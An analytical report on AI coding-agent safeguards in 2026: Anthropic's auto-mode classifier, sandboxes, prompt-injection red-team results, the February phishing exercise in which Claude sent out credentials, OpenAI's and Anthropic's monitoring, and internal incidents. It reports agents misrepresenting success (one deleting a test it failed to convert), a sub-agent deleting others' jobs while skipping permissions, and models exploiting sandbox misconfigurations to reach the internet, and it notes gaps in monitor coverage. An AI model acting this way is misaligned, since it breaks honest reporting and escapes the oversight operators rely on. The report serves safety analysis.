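Anthropic also studied customers' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

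This may not show that auto mode prevents harm, because at the time users had to choose auto mode, and they may have chosen it for safer work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends a similar approach. If many users follow it, manual sessions will include more of the work where serious harm is possible and will look worse even if both kinds of review are equally good.

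The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, auto mode's percentage would fall without anyone being safer. The comparison is still mildly reassuring, since a classifier that performed terribly in practice would probably not look this good. Anthropic could have learned much more by giving the new default to a random half of new users for a few weeks and comparing the two groups.

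### Tests with attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

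Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already studied some of them, so the 7% makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, but the gains on unseen attacks suggest that it did more than memorise examples. Anthropic also says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the figure isn't an estimate of misses in normal use.

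Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

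These results are impressive for Claude, but they are weak evidence of auto mode's effect. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The effect of automatic review is much clearer in Codex, where Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

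The comparison between companies also needs care. Trajectory Labs gave both agents its own browser connection and did not test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, shortly before Anthropic published the results. Ten runs of one scenario also give much less information about new kinds of attack than ten different scenarios would.

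### Willison's objections

In March, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they are not deterministic, so an attack that fails today might work on another try. He wanted a sandbox by default, with firm limits on file access and network connections. He also noticed that auto mode lets the agent install packages that a project already lists. If an attacker takes over one of those packages and the project doesn't specify an exact version, the agent could install the malicious update without breaking a rule.

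Willison told Wu in July that he still mostly ran Claude Code in bypass mode and felt guilty about it, though he had recently begun to use auto mode by default. After the August results, he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it had missed, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He still couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop a malicious package that looked like an ordinary part of the project.

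Wu had said that the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack" its testers had found, but conceded that auto mode "doesn't catch 100% of things". In late August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode. The attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, but *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) notes that this is based on five runs per set-up, which Rehberger describes as small samples. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked Claude from stopping it.

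Rehberger's attack doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result because it did not depend on Claude obeying hidden instructions, as Willison acknowledged in a correction. But it supports Willison's broader point that a classifier can do well on the attacks in a test and still fail on one that nobody thought to include. Willison agrees with Rehberger that unattended agents belong in a sandbox or similar container, with limited network access and no access to the user's credentials.

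When Anthropic launched auto mode, it recommended using it in isolated environments, and its documentation still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Anthropic also advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In March, it said that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Those users now have to change a setting to get the old behaviour back.

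For the much larger group of users who approve almost everything, the evidence favours auto mode over prompts, even allowing for each study's weaknesses. It is weak support, however, for going without a sandbox. Claude Code can use auto mode and a sandbox together, but Anthropic has made only auto mode's classifier a default.

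## Anthropic's sandboxes and network limits across its products and its own systems

Auto mode's classifier judges whether each action is dangerous, and a sandbox limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. Anthropic isolates Claude from the start in claude.ai and Claude Cowork, and it blocks outbound traffic by default on its own computing clusters. But Claude Code still starts without a sandbox on a customer's own computer. The table compares the environments as they were in October and November 2026.

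| Environment | Isolation from the start | What someone has to switch on | What the agent can reach by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude runs in claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Wider network access | Files in the session and connected services; outside addresses depend on the plan |
| Claude Cowork in the cloud | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, with a network filter | Access to local folders and other services | Web search and any permitted addresses |
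| Claude Cowork on the user's computer | Virtual machine for shell commands and code | Access to local folders and other services | Web search and any permitted addresses |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | None from the operating system; auto mode reviews most actions | The sandbox | Whatever the user's account can reach, unless a rule or auto mode stops it |
| Anthropic's computing clusters | Block on outbound traffic | Any exceptions | Only the outside addresses that Anthropic permits |

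### Claude.ai and Claude Cowork

Claude can write and run programs in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic runs them on its own servers in a container, a closed-off workspace that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer. The container mainly protects Anthropic's servers, and its customers from one another, so Anthropic has its own reasons to keep it on.

On Team plans, Anthropic lets code in the container reach package managers, the services programmers use to download software libraries. New Enterprise organisations start with no outside network access. Owners can change these settings.

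Anthropic built Cowork for office workers and at first ran the whole agent, including the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Claude could see only two folders on the computer, its own settings folder and the one the user had chosen, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. No program outside the virtual machine could grant Claude an exception. Claude Code does have such a program, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get that program to run a command without the sandbox.

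Anthropic later moved the controlling program out of Cowork's virtual machine and left only shell commands and code inside. The company says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. But Claude's file tools now run outside it too, so restricting them depends on software that Anthropic wrote. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the desktop app's permission checks limit those tools to folders the user has connected.

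In July 2026, TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that Cowork would run in the cloud by default, initially as a beta. By October, Pro and Max users could run a task on their own computers only if they had started it there before 6 October. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* adds that the newest version, which combines chat and Cowork, has no local option. Enterprise customers still have to turn on cloud sessions.

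Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys afterwards. All traffic leaving the sandbox goes through a filter outside it, where Claude can't change the rules. The sandbox holds only credentials that expire within hours. Claude can reach files on the user's computer only through the desktop app, which opens just the connected folders. Claude also needs the user's explicit permission to delete a file permanently.

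Anthropic does not apply an organisation's network settings to web search, to the tool that fetches web pages, or to connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* also states that isolation "doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access you've granted". SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reported flaws in the local virtual machine. Anthropic did not consider them a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the user's computer.

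### Claude Code's sandbox is still optional

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands in *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025), arguing that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's private keys if network access were open, or escape the sandbox and regain network access if file access were unrestricted. Anthropic also encouraged other AI companies to adopt the technology for their own agents.

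More than a year later, on 24 November 2026, Anthropic still left the sandbox off by default and told users to turn it on if they wanted the operating system to restrict shell commands.

Users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves, though two 2026 articles could give the impression that it is on by default. Anthropic wrote in its May article on containment that the sandbox denies network access "by default", and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) repeated this in July. Both were describing the sandbox's settings once it is on, and neither mentioned that users have to enable it. Anthropic's article also lists the local workspace as the area that Claude Code could damage, which is roughly right with the sandbox on. Without it, as Anthropic acknowledges, a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account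 can.

Once a user turns the sandbox on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can't change Claude Code's settings files, even inside the project. Their network traffic must go through a filter that permits no addresses at first. When a command needs a new address, Claude Code asks the user in Manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode.

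The sandbox still has large openings:

- Commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to hide, so users have to name them.
- The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file and web tools run outside it, as do local connectors.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. The user or the classifier normally has to approve this, but in bypass mode nobody does.
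- In bypass mode, commands can also reach new addresses without approval, unless the user has locked the list.

Turning on the sandbox to make bypass mode safe therefore gives much less protection than users might expect. Users can confine the whole agent by running Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, and Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for unattended work.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in internal testing, because Claude Code can skip the prompt for a command that the sandbox confines. The figure measures convenience rather than how much harm the sandbox prevented. Auto mode now removes most prompts without a sandbox, so users have lost the most obvious reason to turn the sandbox on, although the security reason remains.

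### The February exercise

The best evidence for that security reason is a February 2026 phishing exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. The prompt arrived in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Because all 25 runs repeated the prompt that had fooled one person, the result shows how reliably Claude obeyed that prompt, not how many employees would have fallen for the email.

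Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked. A network control could have blocked the upload no matter who asked for it, and a file boundary could have kept the credentials out of reach. Anthropic's defences in the model itself check actions against what the user wants, so they couldn't help here. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

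The prompt was still a hazard after the exercise, because staff shared it on Slack to discuss it and some of the company's agents read Slack. After someone pointed this out, the team added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

On a laptop with Claude Code's default settings, neither of the limits that Anthropic recommends is in place, so auto mode has to stop the theft. Anthropic bars the classifier from approving such transfers, even at the user's request. That rule might well stop the February prompt, so Anthropic's conclusion that only the environment could help was probably too strong. But the classifier still has to recognise the theft, and it missed some in Anthropic's March tests. In a footnote to the May article, Anthropic described auto mode as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one",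 but most new users now get auto mode without the sandbox.

Even with the sandbox on, its default settings would let Claude read the credentials, and an attempt to send them to a new address would only prompt a request for approval. In Manual mode, an employee who had just pasted in the attacker's prompt might well approve it. To get the protection Anthropic describes, the user also has to block access to the credential files and lock the list of permitted addresses. Claude's file-reading tool needs its own permission rule because it runs outside the sandbox.

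Anthropic offers another option for credentials the agent needs to use. Commands receive only a placeholder, and the network filter inserts the real value in requests to approved addresses. An administrator can enforce most of these protections across a company, but a person working alone has to find the settings and combine them correctly.

Users of Claude Code's cloud version can skip much of this work. Anthropic runs each cloud session in a separate virtual machine with limited network access by default, and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside that machine. If someone ran the February prompt there, Claude couldn't access the credentials on their laptop.

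### How Anthropic hardened its own systems

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that traditional access controls could not handle.

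Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic blocks outbound traffic from its clusters by default. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. An agent on a cluster that follows a malicious instruction can now take data from fewer systems and send it to fewer places.

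Anthropic's clusters therefore have much stricter network limits than a customer's laptop running Claude Code, but the two do different work. Cluster jobs usually contact a fairly predictable set of machines, which Anthropic can list in advance, while a programmer's agent may need a new package or documentation site at any moment.

Comparing employees' laptops with customers' laptops would be fairer. Since Anthropic's most autonomous internal agents have sandboxing *or* auto mode, some of its engineers may run Claude Code without a sandbox. If so, the default on laptops is a weakness that Anthropic shares with its customers, and there is no gap between them.

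The difference is clearer in how carefully Anthropic checks that a sandbox is working. After models running with fewer safeguards reached the internet from a partner's misconfigured test environment, Anthropic asked partners to verify the isolation before every such cybersecurity evaluation, and it does the same internally. Its review of recent internal evaluations found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

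If Anthropic misconfigures sandboxes, its customers probably will too. Yet when its sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default continues without one. Cowork on a user's computer instead stops running shell commands until its virtual machine recovers.

### Two boundaries that failed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in how Claude Code behaved before the user agreed to trust a project folder. In the clearest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at startup and ran a command in them before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing such files.

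The sandbox is no substitute for this fix, because commands that Claude Code launches from its settings run outside the sandbox. A related weakness lasted longer. Users can forbid Claude to retry failed commands outside the sandbox, but before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override that choice. Anthropic had fixed this by late October 2026.

The other failure was the attack on Claude Cowork. Cowork's network filter checked only the destination of each request, so it let stolen files through to Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic added a second filter inside the virtual machine, which lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries the credential issued to that machine. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's software.

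Anthropic now treats permitting an address as permitting every function available there. It also warns Claude Code users who set up their own list that permitting a broad site such as GitHub can create a route for stolen data, because the filter checks the site's name but does not normally inspect encrypted traffic. The exceptions on Anthropic's own clusters presumably need the same care.

Both failures came from faults in software Anthropic wrote, while the established isolation tools underneath did not fail. So limits on the environment can miss attacks too, which slightly weakens the lesson of the February exercise. But engineers can usually close a hole in a network filter with a fixed rule, whereas auto mode's classifier has been harder to correct.

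### Anthropic's reasons for unequal isolation

Anthropic isolates Cowork more strictly than Claude Code mainly because office workers have less technical expertise than programmers. But that expertise protects programmers less than Anthropic first hoped. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, which gets harder as commands become more complicated and people run several agents at once.

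Programmers' expertise is an even weaker reason to start them without a sandbox now that auto mode is the default. In May, Anthropic called Claude Code's design a "human-in-the-loop sandbox", but the human now does much less of the reviewing. Programmers' expertise is still a good reason to let them loosen a sandbox that gets in their way.

Anthropic makes the same distinction between products in Claude for Government, whose customer has unusually high security needs. It always runs commands from chat and Cowork in a virtual machine but runs coding sessions directly on the workstation.

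Business customers also worried that endpoint detection software, which companies install on employees' computers to spot suspicious activity, couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offered logs that administrators could collect afterwards, but conceded that these were not the same as live monitoring. By 27 November 2026, Anthropic had a beta version for macOS and Windows that lets administrators run their own detection software inside the virtual machine. It doesn't cover cloud sessions. The loss of visibility is a fair objection to virtual machines, but it doesn't explain why Claude Code's sandbox is off, because that sandbox uses features of the computer's own operating system rather than a virtual machine.

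Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there and could break when the virtual machine updated. Some also had to communicate with databases or other programs on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which local connectors to allow, as they would with other software. Cloud sessions remove the need to start a virtual machine on the user's computer, but Anthropic's servers then process any local files that Claude opens, so some customers may reasonably prefer to keep running the virtual machine locally.

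Reliability is the best argument for caution about sandboxing Claude Code. When Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine, the whole product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Claude Code's sandbox causes smaller problems, but programmers would meet them often. Docker, a popular tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside it, and most database software can't connect. On macOS, some common ways of sending code to a server fail. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows. Programmers who ran into these errors on their first day might switch to bypass mode and keep using it.

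OpenAI's experience suggests such problems are manageable, since Codex runs with its sandbox on by default and OpenAI built a new sandbox for Windows. Anthropic could begin with macOS, where its sandbox needs no extra installation. In auto mode, the classifier already reviews any request to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, so programmers could still get past most errors. The default should also hide common credential files, because Claude could otherwise still read the credentials it gave away in February.

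## Monitoring of agent activity: company staff and customers

Monitoring is needed to catch anything harmful that sandboxes and classifiers let through. OpenAI and Anthropic each use a second model to review their staff's agent sessions afterwards and pass the worrying ones to people. Customers can keep much the same records, but they usually have to set up their own review.

### OpenAI's monitor

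In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the user or the company intended. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received the whole session, including the agent's tool calls, its reasoning and everything it had seen. The unmonitored traffic came mostly from custom or local set-ups.

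OpenAI said that more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand instead says that the monitor takes 30 minutes to review a finished session. In both accounts, the review comes after the agent has acted, although a faster monitor could eventually check actions in advance.

By then the monitoring system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's staff testing the system. The genuine problems included attempts to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models can be overeager but said it had seen no sign of motives beyond the task.

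The more the monitor misses, the less reassuring this is. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not reported. That is a fairly weak test, since employees report only what they notice. Some outsiders objected to having OpenAI's newest model check agents that run on the same model. One of the researchers who worked on the system replied that OpenAI reviews each session several times and that the monitors include older models.

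The 99.9% figure also probably overstates OpenAI's current monitoring coverage across all its agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safeguards, examined the monitoring system in a pilot that gave outside researchers deep access to it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported in October that METR estimated only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's was for coding agents in March, while METR's was for agents in general, on newer models, months later.

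### Anthropic's monitor

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.5 monitored staff sessions in Claude Code and raised roughly 10,000 alarms a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher then reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Coverage was partial and varied by kind of use.

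In pilot tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic sessions that contained subtle attacks. In two sets from outside groups, it caught all 37 sessions in one and 98% of 46 in the other. Anthropic had not tested the filter that removes false alarms, so these results don't show how many of the attacks would have reached the researcher. In real use, neither the supervisor nor employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to the catastrophic risks the report covers. Nearly all the weekly alarms must therefore have been false or fairly minor.

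Anthropic also used a model to compare the stated purpose of proposed code changes with their actual effects, and its security team monitored servers and laptops for intruders and malicious insiders.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents running on its frontier models. This was part of its response to the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Before then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. For its own tests, Anthropic added a real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

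The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats blocking measures like this separately from offline monitoring. Monitoring coverage was still incomplete that month, and without a monitoring record, Anthropic could not confirm why one unmonitored agent had deleted a large number of jobs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so unlike METR's pilot at OpenAI, it did not test the monitoring directly. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

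### The records customers get

| Record | Who can get it | Starting state | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts on the user's machine, from Codex or Claude Code | Any user | Saved | The user |
| Exported logs from Codex or Claude Code | Any user, or an administrator for a whole workforce | Off | A security team, if there is one |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | Enterprise and Edu customers | An administrator has to collect them | Security or compliance staff |
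| Activity logs from Claude Cowork | Administrators | An administrator has to collect them | Security or IT staff |

The information on Codex's export setting is from June 2026. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, Claude Code's export was off until someone configured it, exported logs left out the text of prompts unless someone chose to include it, and transcripts stayed on the machine for 30 days by default.

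A customer with all these records still has nothing like OpenAI's monitor or triage agent. Large companies can build equivalents, but a five-person firm may have nobody with time to look at the logs.

Yet an ordinary customer's sessions contain problems worth finding. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that also makes software for studying agent records. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. In around 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A small firm about to release the software would want to know about this, although Anthropic's monitor looks for much more serious problems.

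### Checks for misuse protect other people

Providers examine customers' traffic, mainly to stop customers from harming others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by users that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. Where appropriate, Anthropic shared what it had learned with the authorities and other companies.

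A check that protects the customer has to detect when the agent does something the customer didn't want. Checks for misuse, such as weapons research or fraud, can miss this. They would have no reason to flag an agent that deletes its user's only copy of a database, because the deletion breaks no rule against misuse. In its February report, Anthropic made the same distinction about its own staff. It ran monitors for misuse, such as bioweapons development, on much of its internal traffic, but those monitors did not target sabotage by the model, so it needed a separate supervisor for that.

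For customers, the February report mentions a much less systematic way to learn about strange behaviour in released models, through thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media posts. These can alert Anthropic to a widespread problem, but they are little help to a customer who never noticed that anything was wrong.

So when a provider says that it monitors its service for safety, customers shouldn't assume that anyone is checking the agent on their behalf.

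### Reasons for the difference

Privacy is the best reason for providers not to give customers the monitoring they give their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly monitor work on their own code, and they can tell the employees doing it that they are monitored. A customer's session might contain a patient's records or another company's source code, which the customer may have promised not to share. Privacy also limits Anthropic's internal monitoring. As of February, a fairly small minority of its employees had opted out, some because they used Claude Code with user data and the monitor didn't yet have the required privacy protections. Anthropic also didn't monitor use of Claude Gov, its version for national security customers on classified networks.

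But this argument applies much less to a customer reading its own sessions than to the provider's staff reading them. It is also weaker against automated checks than human readers, because the provider's servers already process the text while the agent works, and misuse checks already run on some of it. A check for the customer's benefit would be a new use of that data, but would not necessarily give anyone else access to it.

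Contracts can also limit monitoring. Some businesses buy zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers, so it can't review whole sessions after they end. Some automated checks are still possible. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported in September that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Anthropic could probably look for some kinds of misbehaviour by the agent in the same way. Investigating an alert would be harder, because Anthropic would have no transcript to go back to and the customer would have to investigate from a local copy.

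OpenAI uses one of its strongest models to read nearly everything its coding agents do, and it hasn't said what this costs. Customers would pay for similar monitoring through higher prices or a smaller usage allowance, and many would rather not. They could save money by checking only the sessions in which an agent used credentials, deleted files or accessed a production system. Even a small expense would be hard to justify for a student's homework project.

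The shortage of reviewers is a good reason not to send people raw logs, but it may not be a good reason to withhold alerts. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, OpenAI's monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. At that rate, a small firm whose agents ran 4,000 sessions a month would get one alert about every five months, which a manager could easily review. If the firm also wanted alerts about false reports of success, it would get about 80 more a month at Transluce's 2% rate, before counting false alarms. Anthropic's 10,000 weekly alarms show how an unfiltered monitor could overwhelm a small firm. Somebody would have to choose a sensible threshold, and the provider has much more data to base it on than the firm does.

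Logs are also useful to people who don't routinely read them. When files disappear, a saved transcript can show whether the agent deleted them and what it was trying to do. For a household, a transcript saved on the computer is enough, and it doesn't require sending private material anywhere. It should be stored where the agent can't delete it.

### What could run locally or by consent

An ordinary program on the user's computer could provide much of the monitoring an individual needs, without a second model. When a task ends, it could list the files the agent deleted, any it changed outside the project, and the outside addresses it contacted. Users know what they asked for, so they are well placed to spot an entry that doesn't belong. OpenAI and Anthropic could turn on a summary like this by default with little loss of privacy. It would need plain language for people who use personal agents,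 and it should be short, or users will start ignoring it as they do approval prompts.

An ordinary program can't tell whether an agent misrepresented its work or misunderstood a request, so a person or another model has to read the session. Users can ask Codex to read their saved transcripts, but this sends the transcripts back to OpenAI because the model runs in the cloud. A firm that can't accept that could run a smaller model on its own machines, but the smaller model would probably catch less and someone would have to maintain it.

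Providers could let customers opt in to the stronger check. Anthropic's study of harm in real sessions used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, so there is a precedent for asking. That agreement served Anthropic's research, however, and a protective service would need different terms. The provider should send alerts to the customer, and it should delete its copy of the session after the check unless the customer asks for help. It would also have to explain what happens if the monitor finds apparent misuse, because customers are unlikely to sign up for protection from their agent's mistakes if they think a mistake could get their account suspended.

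In a business, an administrator would normally consent to monitoring on everyone's behalf. But the employees whose sessions the monitor reads have privacy interests too, especially if they use the same agent for personal email or medical questions. An administrator who turns on monitoring should tell employees what it covers and who sees the alerts.

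## Internal agent use with fewer safeguards than the public product

People who work for an AI developer sometimes use its models with fewer safeguards than paying customers do. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and its accounts of cybersecurity tests that went wrong. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The cases therefore show how a company can end up without safeguards on internal use, but not whether this happens more often at Anthropic than elsewhere.

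### The deleted computing jobs

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent could start sub-agents to do parts of the work, and old instructions made it launch them with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the option that puts Claude Code in bypass mode. One sub-agent then deleted many jobs. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic found the agents only because of the damage.

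Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitoring covered neither the main agent nor the sub-agents. The company believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake. That is plausible, since another Claude agent at Anthropic once tried to delete the job whose name looked most like the one its user wanted to cancel. But Anthropic has no monitoring record, so it can't rule out that the sub-agent knew the jobs weren't its own.

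The Risk Report covers February to mid-July 2026, when new Claude Code customers still started with approval prompts. With those prompts on, the sub-agent would normally have had to ask before deleting anything. Auto mode might also have stopped it, as it caught the mass process kill described earlier. Many Anthropic staff were already using auto mode, but these sub-agents ran without it.

The employee's set-up was looser than the default, but no looser than that of the many customers who chose bypass mode in that period. Those customers turned it on themselves, whereas at Anthropic it came from instructions that an agent followed, and the employee may not have known about them. The OpenAI settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo` had a similar weakness. Restricting an agent achieves very little if it can choose the permissions of the agents it starts.

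Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. These controls matter more than extra monitoring, which could have revealed the cause of the deletion but not prevented it. In August, the offline monitoring still had gaps, even on the sensitive clusters.

The report also acknowledges simple ways to disable the monitoring, though Anthropic withheld the details from the public version. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that nobody should be able to turn a monitor off without setting off a loud alarm. Anthropic could go further and refuse to run any agent whose activity it isn't recording on its most sensitive clusters. This rule would not require a model to judge whether an action was dangerous, and it would have stopped the employee's agent before it started work.

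### Contractors without biological-misuse filters

Outside vendors supply Anthropic with people who talk to its models and rate their answers. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with making biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any of the traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

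The missing filters were a safeguard on the model rather than an agent setting, since they limit what help a model may give even in a plain chat where it can't run commands or open files. The case is still relevant to the comparison because Anthropic meant the setting that turned the filters off only for internal use, and it ended up applying to tens of thousands of people whom vendors had hired and vetted. Ordinary customers using the same models had the filters on. A setting that turns off an agent's approval prompts or sandbox could spread in the same way.

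The setting also turned off the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so the only way to find misuse was to go back to the raw transcripts. If it had disabled only the blocking, Anthropic might have noticed that flagged conversations were not being blocked.

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 5, which it prompted to look for harmful biological content in everything the users had written. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

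| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, known as red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and, in its view, an attacker would need repeated help over weeks. thezvi disagrees, arguing that someone stuck on only one or two steps might get substantial help from a single conversation.

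Another weakness of the review is that staff read fewer than one in twelve of the flagged transcripts that looked like red-teaming. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. The attacker's questions would then have looked like red-teaming, because the job was to ask for dangerous information. Reading the other 348 transcripts would be a modest amount of work for a company that has just discovered an eleven-month failure.

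Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the filters were still off, and it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has now raised its February rating for the affected risk from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. That seems right, because a company can easily test whether its classifiers catch dangerous requests without checking that all of its traffic goes through them.

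The feedback platforms had another security failure. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Most paying customers could not use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic was keeping it from general release over its hacking ability. It too ran without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data.

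### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Anthropic removes some safeguards when it tests how well a model can hack, because the filters in its released products would block much of the activity the test is meant to measure. In the tests that went wrong, the models ran without those filters or the usual monitoring for misuse, though Anthropic notes that they kept their ordinary safety training.

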